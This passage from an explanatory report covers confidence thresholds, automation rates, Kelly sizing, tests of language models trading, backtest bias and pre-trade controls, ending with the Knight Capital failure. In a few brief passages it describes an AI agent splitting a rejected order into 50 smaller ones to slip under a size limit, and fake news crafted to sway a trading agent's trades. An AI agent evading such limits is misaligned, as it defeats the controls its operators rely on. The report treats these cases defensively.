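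If nobody is available to review, the firm needs only one threshold, the probability at which posting and refusing have the same expected cost. If a wrong posting loses $400 and a wrong refusal loses $40, that threshold is 400/(400 + 40), or about 0.91. It would be 0.50 only if the two mistakes cost the same.

### The default of 0.50

Many developers nevertheless leave the threshold at 0.50, the default in decision-model services. At that setting, even a model that ranks cases well can miss half of those it should flag, as Jev did with the hijacking messages. In an extreme example from *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026), every faulty case scores 0.40 and every good one 0.10, so a threshold of 0.30 separates them perfectly but 0.50 flags nothing.

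Husain and Saha tested six decision models on 100 logs from an AI agent that handles apartment rentals. People had marked each log as passing or as containing a failure, such as a botched booking or a missed handoff to a human. The models were Jev, Perplexity's Decider, Liquid's d1 and d1-ultra, Cloudflare's Clef Flash and OpenAI's Decisions API. They judged the models by precision, the share of flagged logs that contain a failure, and recall, the share of all failures that the model flags. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, because the model flags more logs, including more that pass.

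Husain and Saha wanted at least 80% on both measures for an automatic alert. Decider, d1-ultra and OpenAI's service could reach that at some threshold. Jev, d1 and Clef Flash could not, although d1 and Clef Flash gained more from a tuned threshold than any of the three that qualified.

*Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai* (Levin, 2026) gives a smaller example, in which Google's Gemini Decision 1 had to pick out billing questions from 20 support tickets. Two of the ten billing tickets scored 0.415 and 0.406. One asked about users beyond the plan's limit, and the other requested last year's statements for an audit. With a threshold of 0.50, the software would have sent both to the wrong queue.

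Husain and Saha chose thresholds that maximize F1, which gives precision and recall equal weight. That is reasonable for comparing models, but an invoice pipeline should set its thresholds by what each kind of mistake costs. A missed mismatch costs $400 and an unnecessary review costs $6, so the firm should accept very low precision to get high recall. Among invoices with a 1.5% chance of a mismatch, clerks would review about 67 to find one error, and the reviews would cost about as much as the error. A manager who sees 66 reviews find nothing may be tempted to post more invoices without review, even though the threshold is set correctly.

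### How many labeled cases a threshold needs

Levin recommends labeling at least 100 to 150 cases of each answer before choosing a threshold, and more if one answer is rare. The labels can come from existing records, such as which team resolved each support ticket, if the records are correct and cover the same question the model is given. By Levin's standard, 100 rental logs in total are too few to settle on a threshold. If 40 of them contained failures, a measured recall of 80% would be uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. Husain and Saha reduce one source of error by choosing the threshold on four-fifths of the logs and testing it on the remaining fifth, then repeating the process until each fifth has been used for testing.

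When PayPal's researchers retrained one of their decision models on a later version of its training data, its accuracy on 111 difficult questions rose from 61.3% to 73.0%. *Our Own Jev* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the jump as a warning about how unstable small evaluations can be, rather than as evidence of a better model.

A change in the base rate affects precision too. A threshold that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good cases has a precision of 94% if half the cases are failures, but only 46% if 5% are. Tests with too many easy cases can also make a model look better than it is. The software company HOAi, which automates invoices and other work for community managers, added rejected invoices, cases close to its thresholds and failed name matches to its tests. One model's pass rate fell from 91% to 80%, according to HOAi's *how we evaluate ai agents*.

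### How much the firm can automate

In selective prediction, a model acts only on cases where its confidence meets a set threshold. Researchers measure its coverage, the share of cases it handles, and its error rate on those cases. Both figures are needed, because a model can reach 100% accuracy by handling one easy case and referring the rest. Raising the threshold never increases coverage, and it lowers the error rate only if the more confident answers are more often correct.

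A firm can combine the two by setting a target accuracy and finding what share of decisions it can automate while still meeting that target. In *Beveridge*, Jothi (2026) did this for Jev, five general language models and two of his own open-weight decision models, using 10,238 answers about business documents, typed decisions and the safety of requests.

| Model | Accuracy on all answers | Automated at 95% accuracy | Automated at 90% accuracy |
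|---|---|---|---|
| Beveridge-Large-C (0.4 billion parameters) | 87.0% | 76% | 93% |
| Beveridge-Pro-C (26 billion) | 86.0% | 69% | 90% |
| Jev | 81.1% | 59% | 77% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 81.4% | 0% | 74% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 82.2% | 0% | 71% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 78.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 71.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 68.7% | 0% | 0% |

Jev and gpt-oss were almost equally accurate overall, but at the higher target Jev could automate 59% of the decisions and gpt-oss could automate none. Each general model gave the same top confidence score to between 23% and 67% of its answers. A threshold can't separate answers with identical scores, so a firm has to automate all of that group or none of it. For every general model, less than 95% of the group was correct.

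The zeros apply to confidence figures that the language models wrote out as text, with a single prompt format and little or no reasoning. Token probabilities can be much better, as the tests of Qwen showed. Beveridge also had an advantage over Jev, because more than half of the answers came from documents Jothi had generated, and similar generators had supplied part of Beveridge's training data. Jothi chose each cutoff using the same answers on which he reported the result, so a firm that has to set its threshold in advance will probably automate somewhat less.

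A target for average accuracy can also lead a firm to automate too much. Suppose 1,000 invoices are 99% right and the next 500 are 87% right. Together they are 95% right, so a firm with a 95% target could post them all. But the last 500 include 65 errors, which cost $26,000, and reviewing them would have cost $3,000. The cost formula avoids this because it applies to each case separately.

### Confidence outside the training domain

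On business documents like those in its training data, Beveridge-Pro-C gave 89.7% of its answers a confidence of at least 0.8, and 95.0% of those were right. On customer-support requests, which its training had not covered, it gave 98.8% of its answers at least that confidence, but only 88.3% of those were right. With a threshold of 0.8, moving to the unfamiliar task would have raised the automation rate while more than doubling the error rate among automated answers, so a firm that watched only the automation rate would have thought the pipeline was improving.

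Beveridge-Large-C, its smaller sister model, had the opposite problem on a public test of typed decisions. It gave only 14.0% of its answers a confidence of at least 0.8, and 97.1% of those were right. The same threshold would have sent the other 86% of cases to people, although the model answered about three-quarters of all the questions correctly.

The river model did much worse when Yu and colleagues applied it at ten other measuring stations. It was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, depending on the station, but a rule based on its confidence sent only 8% to 36% of days to a reviewer. A separate check, which compared each day's measurements with the training data, marked every day at every station as unfamiliar and referred them all. That was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, assuming unlimited reviewers who never made mistakes. Such a check can stop a model from acting in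 settings unlike its training data, but the firm still needs labeled data from a new setting before it can automate anything there. The manufacturer would therefore refer invoices in a new language or layout until clerks had labeled enough of them.

### Large losses, shared errors and long chains

The threshold of 0.985 came from an average loss of $400 per error. That average could consist of 99 invoices on which an error costs $100 and one on which it costs $30,100. At a probability of 0.99, the software would post the large invoice without review, saving $6 but accepting an expected loss of $301. It would also send a small invoice at 0.95 to a clerk for a $6 review, even though the expected loss from posting it is $5.

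Errors that occur together create a different problem. If each of 10,000 invoices has an independent 1.5% chance of being wrong, the firm can expect about 150 errors, usually between 125 and 175. Suppose instead there is a 1.5% chance that a software update makes all 10,000 wrong. The expected loss is $60,000 in both cases, so the cost formula gives the same threshold. But after a bad update the firm would lose $4 million at once. Thresholds on individual cases can't protect it from that, so it also needs a limit on the total amount the pipeline can post before a person checks.

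A model's errors can be concentrated in a few kinds of question. Beveridge-Large-C correctly answered 93.0% of 5,700 questions about generated business documents, but only 27.0% of those about how late an invoice was paid. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 35.3%. A firm that used the model to charge late fees would therefore have got accuracy far below 93%. This question and a related one about payment status were two of the 19 kinds of question, but they accounted for about four-fifths of the errors. Both require comparing dates with today's date, which Jothi advises developers to do in ordinary code.

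Errors accumulate over a chain of decisions. If a pipeline takes ten independent steps and each is right 95% of the time, all ten are right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 98.5% per step, all ten are right 86% of the time. For the whole chain to be right 95% of the time, each step has to be right about 99.5% of the time. Referrals accumulate in the same way. If each step handles 76% of cases without a person, and the referrals are independent, only about 6% of cases get through all ten steps without being referred.

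Real chains are more reliable than this because their steps share some errors, as with the three questions about one invoice, and a later step may catch an earlier mistake. The firm can't tell how much this helps from the separate accuracy figures, so it has to test complete invoices and set the threshold on the probability that everything needed for the posting is right. This matters especially with decision models, because TypeSafe's advice to split a judgment into narrow questions makes the chain longer.

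### One threshold or several

Vendors sometimes suggest thresholds by type of work. Nyckel's *Tuning Confidence Thresholds* recommends at least 0.95 for medical triage, legal review and action on fraud, 0.90 for content moderation and financial routing, and 0.85 for support tickets. If a review costs $6, the formula produces these thresholds when a mistake costs $120, $60 and $40 respectively. A cost of $40 is plausible for support tickets, but $120 is far too low for most medical or legal mistakes. Nyckel advises starting cautiously and loosening the threshold later, but a firm with expensive errors would need to start well above these numbers.

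A single threshold is easy to explain, and the firm can use all its labeled cases to test it. If most errors cost about the same, dividing the cases into tiers gains little. Once losses differ by a factor of ten or more, the right thresholds are too far apart for one number to work. The next table applies the cost formula with a $6 review and adds the smallest test that could support each threshold. The test sizes come from a formula that Lonkar gives. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most e, a firm needs ln(0.05)/ln(1 − e) independent cases with no errors among them.

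| Loss from a wrong posting | Threshold | Test cases needed, with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | 0.85 | 19 |
| $400 | 0.985 | 199 |
| $4,000 | 0.9985 | 1,996 |
| $40,000 | 0.99985 | about 20,000 |

Every error in the test raises the number of cases needed, and so does any similarity between cases. Lonkar warns that a hundred invoices from one supplier's template are not a hundred independent tests. Jev's probabilities have only two decimal places, too few to tell the last two thresholds apart.

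Yu and colleagues faced the same shortage of evidence when they built a more elaborate estimate of the river model's errors from six signals. It ranked errors slightly better than the model's own confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869. But the high-stakes decisions depended on recognizing risks of about 1%, and there were only 1,195 days of data to learn from. With the new estimate, 44% of days went to review, compared with 31% under the simpler rule, and the total cost was about a third higher.

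For the manufacturer, this favors a few tiers, with a ceiling above which a person always decides. It might post small invoices when the model's probability is above 0.85 and medium-sized ones when it is above 0.985, and send every large one to a manager, much as approval limits in ERP software already do. The tiers should reflect what the firm could lose, which can differ from the invoice amount. A changed bank account on a $200 invoice could divert every later payment to that supplier, so it belongs in the top tier. Lonkar suggests separate limits for errors in critical fields such as amounts, currencies and account numbers, so that accuracy on addresses can't offset errors in account numbers.

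If the thresholds still produce more referrals than the clerks can handle, the firm should start with the reviews that save the most money, which are not always those where the model is least confident. Reviewing an invoice with a 70% chance of a match and a possible loss of $100 saves an expected $24 after the cost of the review. Reviewing one with a 99% chance and a possible loss of $30,100 saves $295. The remaining referrals have to wait, because lowering the threshold to clear the queue would post invoices that are worth reviewing. If no threshold satisfies both the firm's limit on errors and its capacity for reviews, Lonkar concludes that the system does not qualify to run on its own.

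## Turning a forecast into the size of a trade

Posting an invoice is a yes-or-no decision, so once the probability passes the threshold, it doesn't matter by how much. A trade can be any size, and funds usually buy more when the forecast is stronger. An overconfident model therefore triggers trades the fund should have skipped and makes the good trades too large. Trades that are too large can lose money over time even if the forecasts behind them are better than chance.

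### From the probability to the order

Suppose a fund's model expects a share to return 0.1% over the next day, with a standard deviation of 1%, which gives a 54% chance of a rise. If buying the share and selling it a day later costs 0.075%, including fees and the gap between buying and selling prices, the expected profit is 0.025%, or $250 on a $1 million purchase. At a probability of 53%, the expected return would be about 0.075%, equal to the costs, so the fund buys only when the probability is above 53%.

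The fund's whole profit therefore depends on one percentage point of probability. Distinguishing 54% from a coin toss takes about a thousand trades. Distinguishing it from 53% takes about 16 times as many, because the gap is a quarter as wide and the number of trades needed grows with the inverse square of the gap.

The expected return depends on the size of the moves as well as the probability of a rise. If the standard deviation were 2%, the same 54% would imply an expected return of 0.2%. The losses may also be larger than the gains. A share that gains 1% on 54% of days and loses 1.2% on the rest loses 0.012% a day on average. A decision model asked "Will this share rise tomorrow?" gives only the 54%, so the fund needs another forecast for the size of the moves.

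A fund can start sizing a position by dividing the expected profit by the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. Here that is 0.00025/0.0001, or 2.5, so the fund would borrow money to hold two and a half times its capital in one share. This calculation assumes that the forecast is exactly right and that the share is the fund's only investment. In practice, funds limit each holding, perhaps to 3% of capital, as well as groups of holdings that tend to fall together. With a 3% limit, the fund would buy the same amount whether the forecast was 54% or 60%, which gives some protection against overconfidence.

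A large order also pushes the price up as the fund buys. Suppose each $1 million bought adds 0.01% to the cost of the whole order. The expected profit on $X million is then X × (0.025% − 0.01% × X), which peaks at about $156 for a purchase of $1.25 million and falls to zero at $2.5 million. For a big fund or a thinly traded share, this price impact can limit the size of the trade more than the probability does.

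The last step is to compare the target with what the fund already holds. If the target is $300,000 and the fund holds $250,000, it needs another $50,000 of shares, and at $50 each the order is for 1,000. Torres, Cheng and Huang (2026), in *FinAbstain*, write the return after costs as

net return = z × r − κ × |z − z_prev|

where z is the new position as a share of capital, z_prev the previous one, r the share's return and κ the cost per dollar traded. The cost applies only to the change, so a forecast can be too weak to justify buying but strong enough to justify holding. If the expected return for the next day falls to 0.05%, a new purchase would lose money after costs. A fund that already owns the share has to pay the selling cost whether it sells today or tomorrow, so it expects to gain 0.05% by waiting. The trading engine receives the order for 1,000 shares only after pre-trade controls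 have checked it.

### The Kelly formula

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published a formula for the stake that makes capital grow fastest over many bets:

f = p − (1 − p)/b

Here f is the fraction of capital to stake, p is the chance of winning, and b is the profit per dollar staked if the bet wins. A losing bet costs the whole stake. If f is zero or negative, the bet isn't worth taking. The formula comes from maximizing the average change in the logarithm of capital, which is p × ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f). Kelly used logarithms because gains and losses compound, so someone who loses 40% needs a 67% gain to recover.

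In an even-money bet, b is 1. If a model gives a 70% chance of winning, the formula gives a stake of 0.70 − 0.30, or 40% of capital. If the true chance is 55%, the right stake is 10%. Staking 40% then changes the logarithm of capital by 0.55 × ln(1.4) + 0.45 × ln(0.6) = −0.045 on average, a loss of about 4.5% a bet, even though the bettor wins more often than not. The next table shows what happens to $10,000 if the true chance stays at 55%.

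| Stated chance | Stake | Average log growth per bet | Typical capital after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 5% | +0.4% | $14,600 |
| 55% | 10% | +0.5% | $16,500 |
| 60% | 20% | −0.01% | $9,900 |
| 70% | 40% | −4.5% | $113 |

Overstating the chance by five points is enough to eliminate the growth, while understating it can only slow the growth or, at worst, keep the bettor from betting.

Averages can hide this damage. At a 40% stake, average capital grows by 4% per bet and reaches about $505,000 after 100 bets. A few extremely lucky runs produce that average, while the median bettor has $113 left. A fund that simulates its strategy many times should therefore look at the median result as well as the average.

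*FinBench* (Ghosh and Devarakonda, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a model is 99% confident but right only 55% of the time. A trader who used the model's confidence in Kelly's formula would stake 98% of capital on an even-money bet, and could lose all of that stake in one trade. The paper proposes a benchmark that scores the probabilities in financial forecasts, but its trial run covered only 33 forecasts, for three shares on one day. The arithmetic supports the paper's warning about overconfidence, but the trial is too small to test it.

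### Staking less than the formula says

Many investors and gamblers stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, a practice called fractional Kelly. When the edge is small, staking c times the right amount gives about 2c − c² of the maximum growth. Half Kelly therefore keeps about 75% of the growth if the forecast is right, and roughly halves the swings in capital. If the model's probability is 70% and the true probability is 55%, half Kelly at even odds still stakes 20% of capital, and capital doesn't grow. Quarter Kelly stakes 10%, which is the right amount. A fund can't know which fraction it needs until it has compared the model's probabilities with results.

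Another defense is to move the forecast towards the market's. In a prediction market, a contract might pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 50 cents implies a chance of about 50%. The fund can use

adjusted probability = w × model's probability + (1 − w) × market's probability

with a weight w between 0 and 1. If w is 0.25, a forecast of 70% against a market price of 50 cents becomes 55%. When there are no fees, this reduces the Kelly stake to exactly w times its original size, so it has the same effect as fractional Kelly.

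Fees can make the two methods lead to different decisions. Suppose the contract costs 50 cents plus a fee of 2 cents, and the model's forecast is 56%. Quarter Kelly would stake about 2% of capital. Moving the forecast towards the market price first, with a weight of 0.25 on the model, gives 51.5%, which is less than the 52-cent cost, so the fund doesn't trade. If that weight is right, the quarter-Kelly trade has an expected loss.

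The fund can estimate w by checking how much the model's past forecasts added to the information already in the price, and the estimate may be close to zero. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) report that their own language-model forecaster did worse than market consensus in small backtests (tests on past data). Share prices aren't probabilities, but a fund can similarly lower a forecast of an unusually high return towards the share's normal return.

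A fund can also make every trade the same small size and use the probability only to decide whether to trade. This gives up some growth if the model wins more often when it is more confident. But if its 70% forecasts win no more often than its 60% forecasts, betting more on the 70% forecasts only adds risk.

Torres and colleagues propose a system that can decline to forecast. It combines several warning signs, such as disagreement between AI agents and contradictions in the evidence, into one uncertainty score. When the score exceeds a set level, the system can withhold its forecast, look for more evidence, reduce the position or refer the case to a person. In their results, accuracy is 60.6% when the system forecasts every case and 68.8% when it forecasts only 72% of them. Torres and colleagues state repeatedly that these numbers are simulated and serve only to try out the paper's method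 and layout, so it is still unknown whether the system improves accuracy. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless cite the improvement as a finding in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, their survey of language models that trade.

### Forecasts of events after training

A fair test of a language model's forecasts has to use events that happened after its training. Nel (2025) did this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* with 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people trade on the outcomes of elections, sports and other events. Every question resolved after 1 October 2025, the latest training cutoff among the five models tested. Each model answered yes or no and gave its confidence that the answer was "yes" as a number from 0 to 100.

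The models answered 64% to 69% of the questions correctly, while always answering "no" would have scored 60%. The expected calibration error ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Nel concludes that every model was overconfident and that more reasoning made calibration worse.

The conclusion about reasoning is doubtful, because Nel compared GPT-5.2 with other models and not with itself at a lower setting. GPT-5.2's poor score may also come from how it reported probabilities. It answered "no" to 231 of the 300 questions, but the number it gave for the probability of "yes" was above 50% on 299 of them. That number was probably its confidence in its own answer, so the scoring treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". Claude answered "no" 191 times and put "yes" below 50% on 177 questions, which fits the instructions much better. Some of Claude's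 lead in calibration may therefore come from how it reported its probabilities.

Nel also measured how often a model's answer was wrong when it was more than 90% confident, a measure this misunderstanding affects much less. The error rate was 15% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 21% for Claude, 28% for GPT-5.2, 31% for Kimi-K2 and 32% for Qwen3-235B. A calibrated model would have been wrong less than 10% of the time. Each figure comes from only about 50 to 110 answers, but all five models were overconfident, so the finding looks sound for these models and this way of asking.

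Errors of this size can make Kelly staking lose money. At even money, a stated 90% chance leads to a stake of 80% of capital. If the true chance is 72%, the right stake is 44%, and staking 80% shrinks capital by an average of about 2.7% a bet in log terms. Prediction markets also rarely offer even money on an event with a 72% chance. If a contract that pays $1 costs 75 cents, buying it has an expected loss even though it will probably pay out.

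### Six models trading real money

In October 2025 the AI research lab Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures without human intervention. Nof1 describes the experiment, Alpha Arena, in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. Every two to three minutes, each model received prices, technical indicators and the state of its account, and returned a trade with a quantity, an exit plan and a confidence score from 0 to 1. In early trials the models traded so often that fees dominated their results. In response, Nof1 told them to make fewer, larger trades and to tie position size to their confidence.

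In one trade, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026 with a confidence of 0.72. The position was worth about $67,000, more than six times the $10,259 in its account. It planned to sell at $111,000, for a gain of about $1,840, or at $106,361, for a loss of about $1,030. If 0.72 was the chance of reaching the higher price first, full Kelly betting would have meant risking 56% of the account. The model risked about 10%, which is the full Kelly stake for a 42% chance. The trade's record doesn't define what event the 0.72 refers to, so nobody can check whether it was calibrated. The price reached the target about 16 hours later, but one profitable trade is very little evidence of the model's skill.

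Midway through the season, Nof1 wrote that confidence "appears decoupled from actual trading performance". Qwen 3 routinely reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest. Nof1 gave no statistics for this, and in the final balances reported in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, the most confident model came first and the least confident last. Qwen3-Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while the other four ended between $4,126 and $5,799. Six accounts trading for just over two weeks are too few to show whether confidence tracks performance. A proper test would check whether the same model's trades succeeded more often at a confidence of 0.8 than at 0.6.

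Luck could explain the results. The blog post *Zero alpha* (2025) simulated random trading in the same currencies with similar leverage and frequency. About 10% of the random runs did as well as the best model midway, when it had more than doubled its money. If six traders without skill traded independently, there would be a 47% chance that at least one did that well. The real models' results were not independent, because they traded the same few currencies, but singling out the best one still exaggerates the evidence of skill.

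Later contests have not produced a stable ranking. In the next round of Alpha Arena, eight models traded US shares from 20 November to 3 December 2025, according to the student project *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*. Aigazine reports that Grok 4.20 won, after Grok 4 had come fifth in the first round. HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* reports that Qwen, Kimi and Seed led a six-week test in live currency markets in 2026. These rankings compare profits, which don't show whether a model's more confident trades did better.

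### Why backtests flatter language models

Live tests are slow, so most developers run backtests, in which the strategy trades on past prices and news. A language model's training data may already include what happened next, a problem researchers call look-ahead bias. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarkar and Vafa (2025) in which a model given company earnings calls from 2019 named COVID-19 as a risk. Telling the model to ignore later knowledge didn't help.

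Look-ahead bias can greatly inflate backtested trading results. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), cited by Ren and colleagues, compared trading agents before and after their models' training cutoffs. The Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above cash divided by its standard deviation, fell by 51% to 62%. A fall of that size would reduce a backtested ratio of 1.5 to between 0.57 and 0.74. Different market conditions after the cutoff could explain some of the fall, but other evidence also points to look-ahead bias. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained models only on text available at each date. Trading on their forecasts gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two models trained without that restriction. This suggests that at least 54% to 62% of the apparent ability to predict was genuine. The size of the bias also depends on the task, and earlier work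 by the same team found it modest when models predicted next-day returns from news.

Sizing trades from an inflated backtest makes the problem worse. If volatility stays the same, a 51% to 62% fall in the Sharpe ratio means the right Kelly stake is 38% to 49% of what the backtest suggests. A fund that used full Kelly would therefore stake 2.0 to 2.6 times the right amount, and capital shrinks when the stake exceeds about twice the right amount. Half Kelly would cut the stake to 1.0 to 1.3 times the right amount.

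Choosing the best of many backtests adds another error, which affects all kinds of models. If a team tests 100 unrelated strategies that have no skill on one year of data, the best will typically have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 by luck. Zhang and Zhao found the same kind of mistake in their own software for building prediction models, which scored every candidate on the test data and reported the best. Choosing candidates on separate data and enforcing equal computing limits cut the software's win rate against two competitors from 59.4% to 34.3%. Choosing on the test data accounted for only 4.8 points of that fall, and unequal computing time for most of the rest. This error can matter more in trading, because a strategy's expected profit is small compared with the noise. Statisticians can adjust the Sharpe ratio for the number of strategies tried, but Ren and colleagues found no such adjustment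 in the studies they reviewed.

Longer and broader backtests also reduce the reported gains. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) noted that earlier studies typically covered three to eight shares over a few months. When they extended the test to more than 100 shares, including those of companies that later failed, over 20 years, most of the advantage of language-model strategies disappeared.

Testing a strategy on data from after the model's training cutoff avoids look-ahead bias, but a clear result takes a long time. If the strategy's true annual Sharpe ratio is 0.7, a fund needs about eight years of returns to distinguish it from luck at the usual 95% level. Developers replace their models long before that. The fund can assess the model's probabilities sooner, because it can score forecasts for hundreds of shares each day, although shares that move together provide less evidence than the same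 number of independent ones.

### Does better calibration make more money?

The Kelly example proves that an overconfident trader can lose money even with a real edge. It doesn't show how much real trading systems lose this way, since position limits and fees may matter more than errors in the probabilities. In their November 2026 survey, Ren and colleagues write that nobody has yet tested whether language-model traders lose money because miscalibrated probabilities lead them to size their positions badly.

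Conventional financial forecasts provide closer evidence. Wright (2026), in *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions*, fed calibrated and uncalibrated forecasts into the same trading rule and compared the results after costs. The rule traded stock index futures under constraints that included limits on borrowing and on how much it could trade. Wright fixed the analysis plan in advance and tested each forecast on data from after the period used to build it.

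Ordinary calibration treats a five-point error the same way whenever it occurs. Wright's method, utility-weighted calibration, gives more weight to errors that would change the position a lot or cause expensive trades. A small error can matter a great deal when trading is costly or the position is close to a limit, but may matter little when it barely changes the trade.

Wright's method reduced the trading rule's loss, a measure that includes risk and costs, by more than 30%. The rule hit one of its limits in 5.1% of decisions, down from 16.0%. This fits the expected mechanism, since overconfident forecasts lead to positions as large as the limits allow. The Sharpe ratio improved from −3.62 to −2.29 during a period of falling returns, but both versions lost money and did worse than holding cash would have.

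Smaller positions alone could explain some of the reduction in loss, because any losing strategy loses less when it trades less. They are less likely to explain the better Sharpe ratio, because cutting every position by the same proportion leaves the ratio about the same. To isolate the effect of recalibration in a language-model trader, a researcher could record its probabilities, recalibrate them on earlier trades, and run both sets through the same sizing rule. A third run would use the original probabilities but reduce every position by a fixed fraction. If recalibration did no better than the third run, the fund could get the same benefit from fractional Kelly without collecting the data that recalibration requires.

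## Placing limits between the model and the market

The fund's order for 1,000 shares at $50 must pass pre-trade controls, automatic checks that can block it, before it reaches an exchange. Suppose a change to the sizing code puts the dollar amount, 50,000, in the field for the number of shares. The order is now worth $2.5 million, a quarter of the fund's $10 million capital. It is 50 times too large even if the forecast behind it, a 54% chance of a rise, is perfectly calibrated, so a control can catch the mistake only by checking the order itself.

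### The checks on an order

A price collar rejects an order if its price is too far from the market price, for example by more than 2%. It catches misplaced decimal points and orders based on old prices. If the model's price feed freezes at $50 while the share falls to $45, an order to buy at $50 is 11% above the market. The collar needs its own price feed, because the order would look normal against the frozen price. The model's confidence wouldn't reveal the error either, because the model calculated it from the frozen price.

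Limits on the size and value of an order catch errors in quantity. The fund's usual order is about $50,000, so a maximum of $150,000 leaves room for unusual days and stops the $2.5 million order. A separate limit on the number of shares still works if the price is missing or wrong. Raising these limits when the model is more confident would let through more of the oversized orders that an overconfident model produces.

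A position limit caps the total holding, so it can block small orders that would together make the holding too large. Suppose a fund may hold $300,000 of one company's stock and already has $250,000. If the trading engine sends ten orders for $50,000 at once, and the control counts only completed purchases, every order appears to fit and the fund ends up with $750,000. The control therefore has to count open orders as well.

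A loss limit stops trading after the fund has lost a set amount in a day, perhaps 1% of its capital. It catches a model that has stopped working but still produces orders of normal size at normal prices. Such a model's outputs may still show 90% confidence while the fund loses money, so a limit that high confidence could override would fail when the fund most needed it. Prices can also jump before the fund can sell, so the final loss may exceed the limit.

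Message-rate limits cap the number of orders, changes and cancellations per second, which stops software stuck in a fast loop. Slower loops can also be expensive. If the fund bought above 53% and sold below it, a forecast that flickered between 52.9% and 53.1% would make it buy and sell the same shares repeatedly. Each round trip costs $37.50, so one per second would cost $135,000 an hour. This could happen even if every forecast were accurate. A repeated-execution throttle switches a strategy off after it has run a set number of times, and it stays off until a person turns it back on.

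Duplicate checks catch orders that the engine sends twice, for example when the connection drops before a confirmation arrives. The check compares each order's identifier, stock, direction and quantity with recent orders. Engines also split large orders into identical small ones on purpose, so the check has to compare the total sent with the original order. The model's probability can't be used to detect duplicates, because both copies come from the same forecast and have the same probability.

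A kill switch cancels all open orders and stops new ones. A person or another limit can trigger it when the other checks miss a failure. It doesn't reverse completed trades, so someone still has to decide what to do with the shares. It has to work even if the trading engine has frozen. It also can't wait for the model to become uncertain, because an attacker who can change the model's trades may also be able to keep its confidence high. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which a program wrote fake financial news and refined it based on a trading agent's reactions, and 26.7% of the fake items changed the agent's trade.

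### Letting the model propose a trade

In the safest arrangement, the model can propose a trade, but only separate, fixed code can authorize it. The sizing code turns the model's probability into a proposal that states the share, the direction, the quantity and the worst acceptable price. A gateway program then checks the proposal using prices and positions that don't come from the model. If the proposal passes, the gateway sends the order. Only the gateway has the login for the broker's system, so the model has no other way to trade.

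The proposal leaves out the probability, so high confidence can't get an order past a limit. Low confidence can still make an order smaller, because sizing happens before the order reaches the gateway. The gateway's code returns the same result whenever the order, prices and positions are the same, so the firm can test every limit in advance. Ren and colleagues note that language-model agents don't reliably repeat their decisions on identical inputs, so an agent would be a poor choice for this job.

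An AI agent may also try again after a rejection. If the gateway refuses one order for $2.5 million, the agent could send 50 orders for $50,000 each, all of which would pass the size limit. So the gateway also needs limits on the total value of orders per minute and per day.

Trading firms already use much the same design, according to *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB). The FMSB, an industry body, based the review on discussions with its members. They describe price, size and position controls that sit outside the AI and check its output before it can affect the market.

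Regulators have documented what happens when controls fail. A faulty software installation caused Knight Capital's losses in 2012, a typing error caused Citigroup's in 2022, and an employee's unauthorized changes distorted the models at Two Sigma. The same weaknesses would be just as dangerous with a miscalibrated AI model, though none of these cases came from one.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

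*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what went wrong at Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Knight's order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones, still contained a function called Power Peg that the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop if it ran.

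On 27 July 2012, Knight began installing new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders to fill customer orders that were already complete. While the system was still trading, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which set off Power Peg there too.

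Knight took about 45 minutes to stop. By then, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million and later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

The average trade was only about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would have caught nothing. Comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have exposed the problem immediately. A position limit would have worked too. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. If the positions grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million within the first second. Senior staff saw them growing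 on a monitoring screen, but the screen showed no limits, sent no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

A fund with a perfectly calibrated model could lose money the same way, because everything that went wrong at Knight happened after the decision to trade. The failed repair also shows why staff need authority to disconnect a system before they know what is wrong with it. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for deciding when to do so.

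### Citigroup, May 2022

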